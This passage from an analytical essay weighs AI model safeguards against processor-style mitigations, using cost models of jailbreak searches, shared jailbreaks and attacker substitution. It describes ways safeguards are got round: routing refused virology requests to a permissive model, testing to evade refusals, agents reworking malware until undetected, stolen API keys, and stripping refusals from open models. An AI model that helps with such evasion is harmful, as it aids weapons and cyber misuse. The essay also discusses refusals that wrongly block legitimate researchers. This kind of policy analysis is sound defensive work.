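The launch announcement suggests how much biologists lost. In blind comparisons, Anthropic's scientists preferred Mythos 5's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus-class models about 80% of the time. Its protein designers sped up parts of their work about tenfold with Mythos 5. A biologist whose requests fall back to an Opus model misses much of this improvement. Anthropic was testing its own product, but the tests compare Mythos 5 with the kind of model that blocked biologists fall back to.

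Safeguards also reduce the capability available to security testers. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 performs almost the same as Opus 4.8 on offensive hacking tasks because the classifiers consistently catch those tasks. In September, the company recommended that testers use Opus 5 through a verification program for work that Fable 5.1 blocks. On a test of writing exploits for Firefox, Opus 5 succeeded in 131 of 250 attempts, while Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245.

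The loss shrinks as the weaker models improve. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes Opus 5 as cheaper than Fable 5 and better at many tasks. But Anthropic uses Opus 5 as the fallback for biology because it is less capable in that field, so a gap remains in the work biologists need most.

Processor mitigations have similarly uneven effects. A program that rarely crosses a protection boundary loses almost no speed, just as a person who never asks about biology, chemistry or security may never see a fallback. For other people, the loss grows with the number of requests they make in a protected field and the false-positive rate there. An average over all programs or all users understates the loss for those affected most.

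Users have fewer ways to avoid the loss of usefulness from model safeguards than the slowdown from speculative execution mitigations. A programmer can reduce the slowdown by combining several kernel calls into one, and the owner of a machine can turn the mitigations off. But a virologist's work requires asking about viruses, and only the model's developer can relax the safeguards.

The loss of usefulness from model safeguards can also last longer than the slowdown from processor mitigations. Programs that make many kernel calls recovered most of their speed on newer Intel chips. A more accurate classifier would help a student whose homework it mistakes for weapons research, but not a professional virologist using the public model, because Anthropic intends to block that work until it has verified who is asking.

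## When a higher attack cost prevents harm

Raising the cost of an attack prevents harm only if attackers respond by giving up or by doing something less damaging. An attacker who wants money will give up if the attack costs more than it brings in, and will switch if another method brings in as much for less. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, put the first of these choices into a simple model:

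value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding a flaw and developing the attack

Suppose an attack costs $14,000 to develop and earns $20 per victim. The attacker needs 700 victims to break even. If a mitigation doubles the development cost, they need 1,400, and an attacker who can reach only 1,000 has no financial reason to begin.

Carlini and colleagues use the model to explain why criminals concentrate on popular software. An attack on a program with 10,000 users costs less to develop than one on a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times less, so small programs are rarely worth attacking. Language models change this by doing work that used to need a person. In a test on half a million emails from the energy company Enron, a language model found more than 600 passwords, about twice as many as a standard tool. The search cost $60 to $100 instead of $1.50, which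 pays off if a password is worth more than about 40 cents. Prices also fall over time, so an attack can become profitable even if no defence gets weaker.

The attacker's second choice limits what any one defender can achieve. When several routes lead to the same end, the attacker pays only for the cheapest:

effective attack cost = min(cost of route 1, cost of route 2, …)

FAR.AI estimated that an attacker using ready-made tricks would pay about $164 to find a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 and at least $14,200 to find one for Claude Fable 5. If either model can do what the attacker wants, the attacker needs to pay only about $164, however much Anthropic spends on safeguards.

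A price of $14,200 for a jailbreak would stop most petty fraud, but it is small compared with what some criminals expect to make. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking intruder who took about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million for it. A criminal who had to buy the jailbreak for such a job would come out ahead on average with a 1% chance of being paid.

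### Shared jailbreaks and tailored Spectre attacks

Sharing a jailbreak spreads the search cost over many uses. If F is the cost of finding it, n the number of times people use it before the developer repairs it, and c the cost of each use, then

cost per use = F / n + c

If a jailbreak costs $14,000 to find and people use it a thousand times, each use costs $14 plus c. If the developer repairs it after 50 uses, each use costs $280 plus c. Halving the repair time therefore raises the cost per use as much as doubling the cost of finding the jailbreak, provided people use it at a steady rate. At 100 uses a day, a three-week repair, about as long as Anthropic's after the Amazon report, would allow 2,100 uses at under $7 each, plus c.

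The more people use a jailbreak, the sooner the developer is likely to notice it. A group that keeps its jailbreak secret instead of sharing it may be able to use it for longer, but must cover the whole search cost itself. Attackers of an open-weight model don't face this choice, because nobody can repair the copies, so n can keep growing.

For most Spectre attacks, the per-target cost c is large because the attacker has to tailor the attack to each victim's software and machine. If that took $5,000 of work per target, a thousand targets would cost $5,014 each, and sharing the original discovery would save almost nothing.

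Meltdown was easier to reuse because it runs entirely in the attacker's own program. Spectre attacks from web pages were also easier to reuse, because the attacker supplies the code and one script could work on many visitors with the same browser and a similar processor. By this reasoning, browsers needed protection most urgently.

### What the records show

Very few real transient-execution attacks are publicly known. Attacks such as VMScape and Interrupt Injection became public when researchers demonstrated them. Ordinary logs would not record a real attack, so a lack of known victims is weak evidence that there were none.

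The intruders in Anthropic's cases mostly relied on phishing, stolen credentials and flaws in web software or unpatched devices. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that AI models from four companies reached real systems during security tests in summer 2026, in most cases by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. Someone who can log in with a stolen password gains little from reading memory at a few bytes per second. This doesn't show how much the mitigations contributed, because Spectre might have been unattractive to most criminals even without them.

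Misuse of AI models is much better documented. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that Anthropic analyzed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 560 of them had used AI to write malware. The operations in Anthropic's September report include spying, extortion, fraud and research on dangerous viruses.

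These are records of misuse, though, and many of the users didn't need a jailbreak. A Chinese app studio ran more than 4,700 AI personas on dating apps that it advertised as fully human. The personas talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The studio's instructions to the model looked like those for an ordinary role-play product, and no single conversation revealed the fraud. In two other cases, researchers worked on venoms and toxins largely unhindered because Anthropic had designed its biology classifier to stop novices from making known weapons, not to block research on new compounds.

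Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or Mythos-class models in these operations, apart from one distillation case. Strong safeguards should produce this result, but the evidence is limited. Fable 5 had been available for little more than two months when the reporting period ended, and Anthropic can count only the misuse it detects. Some attackers may also have found cheaper models good enough.

### Attackers go where the safeguards are weaker

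One of Anthropic's biology cases shows how easy it can be to switch models. A platform served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, in regions where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. Some were doing research that makes viruses more dangerous. When the platform's developers learned that Claude would refuse certain requests, they sent those requests to a competitor's more permissive model. They also wrote an automated test that failed if a forbidden request reached Claude. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days.

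A safeguard that makes an attacker switch to a weaker model still reduces harm. Another researcher, working on a highly dangerous form of bird flu, used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 because the classifiers on stronger models block such work. Anthropic estimates that the two models mostly gave clerical help with data analysis and study design, far less than a newer model could have given. Anthropic was assessing its own safeguards, but the estimate fits what those models could do. In such cases, the safeguard's benefit is the difference between the help the attacker wanted and the help they got from the weaker model.

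In hacking, that difference has become less important, because an attacker doesn't need the best model if a cheaper one can break into the target. *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) reports tests by XBOW, a security company, on cheaper models such as the open-weight GLM-5.2. Models of this class had struggled with moderately complex tasks six months earlier, but by August they could complete most of them. Their low price also lets an attacker run them many times, and XBOW's head of AI, Albert Ziegler, said that with this extra time they could "leapfrog the big frontier model".

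Events in the autumn support this objection. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. The agency had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, quotes the agency's explanation that attackers combined automated hacking tools with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The NCSC had forecast in an earlier assessment that most threat groups would turn to commercial and open-source models.

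Raising the attack cost on hosted models does not stop people from misusing open-weight ones. The UK AI Security Institute says people can cheaply remove an open-weight model's trained refusals and switch off any monitoring around it. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike told a conference that the safeguards on the older open models these groups use "are easy to overcome". If a model refuses, the attacker can start a new session and try again. In an attack on a healthcare organization in Argentina, the attacker gave the agent only rudimentary instructions, and it found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes.

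### When somebody else pays

Resold and stolen access makes the dollar cost of an attack harder to calculate. An API key is a password that lets software use a hosted model. A thief who steals one gets computing power at someone else's expense, and the thief's traffic looks like a paying customer's. One hacktivist campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys. Affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters used a key from one victim to attack other organizations for about three weeks.

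A jailbreak search that would cost an honest tester $14,000 might only require these attackers to find exposed keys. Raising the number of queries needed still helps, since the key's owner may notice the extra use even if the operator doesn't. But the operator may ban the victim's account, and the thief can switch to another key.

Buyers in criminal markets risk being cheated. Anthropic describes a group that sold discounted access to Claude, secretly passed customers' requests to a different model and installed software that stole their credentials. A buyer who can't check which model they are getting may pay for a strong one and receive a weak one. Attackers may also fail to reach the most restricted models. In one documented case, the intruder who had sought more than $1.5 million in extortion attacked about 30 AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased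 Claude model, but never reached it.

### Automation makes skilled work cheaper

Expert time is a barrier because experts are scarce. When a program does the same work, the attacker needs computing power instead, which gets cheaper over time. Developers and testers already search for jailbreaks automatically, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6 and the UK institute did with Boundary Point Jailbreaking.

The attacks that follow a jailbreak are becoming easier too. A 2025 assessment by Carlini and colleagues is out of date. They judged that language models were not yet as good as experts at finding or exploiting flaws, and would mainly help criminals attack many easy targets. Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking group, two of whose members were undergraduates, that used Claude to search security products and network devices for unknown flaws around the clock. One of the group's automated workflows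 found more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month.

Agents that share information can find more flaws while using fewer tokens per flaw. In Anthropic research that Johnson reports, separate agents found 21 flaws in 15 open-source projects using 6.5 million tokens, or about 310,000 per flaw. A coordinated group found 266 using 27 million, or about 100,000 per flaw.

Automation can also undo a defender's work after an attack has begun. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage had AI agents check whether security products recognized its malware. When the products did, the agents changed the malware and retested it until it went undetected. Detecting a tool used to force its makers to do more skilled work, but now they may need only more computing.

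Automated attacks are easy for defenders to detect because they make many attempts in quick succession. The NCSC warns that this "may not always be the case if future frameworks prioritise stealth" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Defenders also can't detect attempts they can't observe, such as a jailbreak search on an attacker's own copy of an open-weight model.

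### The adaptation buffer

The UK institute accepts that safeguards won't prevent all misuse, but defends them because they give people time to prepare. An "adaptation buffer" is the time between when defenders learn of or anticipate a dangerous capability and when malicious people can put it to practical use. During that time, governments can strengthen rules, companies can repair weaknesses, and defenders can use the capability themselves.

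The buffer's length depends on how quickly less protected models catch up. In December 2025 the institute estimated that open models were four to eight months behind the leading closed ones. If the safeguards on a leading model held perfectly, they would therefore delay wide access to a new capability by about that long after the model's release. Any warning before the release would lengthen the buffer. If someone found and shared a universal jailbreak after two months, the buffer would end early for that capability.

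Software makers used their time in 2026 to fix flaws. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in one month. As late as 3 November, experts had not seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a marked rise since September. Both statements can be true if attacks grew much less than repairs did, or if incidents were reported late.

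This sequence suggests a buffer of at least a few months, but it is not evidence that safeguards created it. Criminals may have been slow to adopt the new tools. The November attacks also exploited known weaknesses, many of which organizations could have fixed long before. A buffer helps only those who use it to fix flaws, and the many new patches did not protect organizations that had left old flaws open.

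Defenders may also need more time than attackers. David Chismon, an NCSC official, argued in September that defenders couldn't yet use AI as freely. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) was published on 1 December, after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test the UK institute had built. The test contained no planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). If the institute's earlier estimate of how far open models lag still holds, they could have similar abilities between April and August 2027. Defenders could use that time to follow the NCSC's advice to put fewer systems on the internet and install patches within hours.

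### When one success is enough

Average costs matter less when a single success could kill many people. Someone who wants to start an epidemic isn't comparing revenue with expenses, so the money model barely applies to them. Carlini and colleagues also leave out states, which already have the resources for sophisticated attacks.

A higher cost can still reduce the number of people able to try and each one's chance of success. If k groups each have an independent probability p of succeeding, the chance that at least one does is

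1 − (1 − p)^k

If 100 groups each have an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. If safeguards put the attack out of reach of 90 of them, that chance falls to just under 10%. Cutting the chance to 0.1% for each of the 100 groups has about the same effect. These numbers are invented, but they show why a safeguard can be very valuable and still leave too much risk. If one skilled group publishes a jailbreak, many of the groups that were excluded by the effort of finding one may be able to attack after all.

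For biological weapons, the attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. A model could matter most to people who lack expertise. The UK institute found that non-experts using leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as those using only the internet. Novices who need that help are also the least able to develop a new jailbreak. A state laboratory has expertise, money and other models, and the virologists' platform shows that such users will keep returning after a ban.

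### Which attackers a higher cost stops

The case for raising attack cost is strongest when the attacker needs a capability that only well-protected systems offer and can't spend long searching for an attack that works, and weakest when the attacker can do the same work with ordinary requests or a model they control.

| Attacker and aim | Likely effect of raising the cost | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
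| Novice seeking expert help with a biological weapon | Strong while open models lag | Needs the model's expertise and has little skill at jailbreaking |
| Criminal seeking hacking ability that only leading models have | Useful for months | Cheaper models catch up |
| Criminal exploiting known flaws | Weak | Cheap open models are good enough |
| Fraudster whose requests look harmless | Very weak | Doesn't need a jailbreak |
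| State-backed group | Weak without identity checks and monitoring | Can pay, wait and return under new names |
| Criminal considering Spectre against ordinary computers | Strong | Each target needs work, and stolen passwords are easier |
| Skilled spy after a key on a shared cloud machine | Weaker | The key is small and valuable, and there may be no easier route |

The "strong" rating for novices is based more on reasoning than on records, because novices who give up leave no record. The rating would also no longer hold if an open-weight model offered the same expert help, or if someone published a jailbreak that kept working until the novice had finished. The evidence for the "weak" rating on known flaws is much better, because the NCSC and CrowdStrike have both seen attackers use cheap models to exploit them. Repairing the victims' systems helps more against these attacks than making any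 one model harder to jailbreak. The NCSC says good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen.
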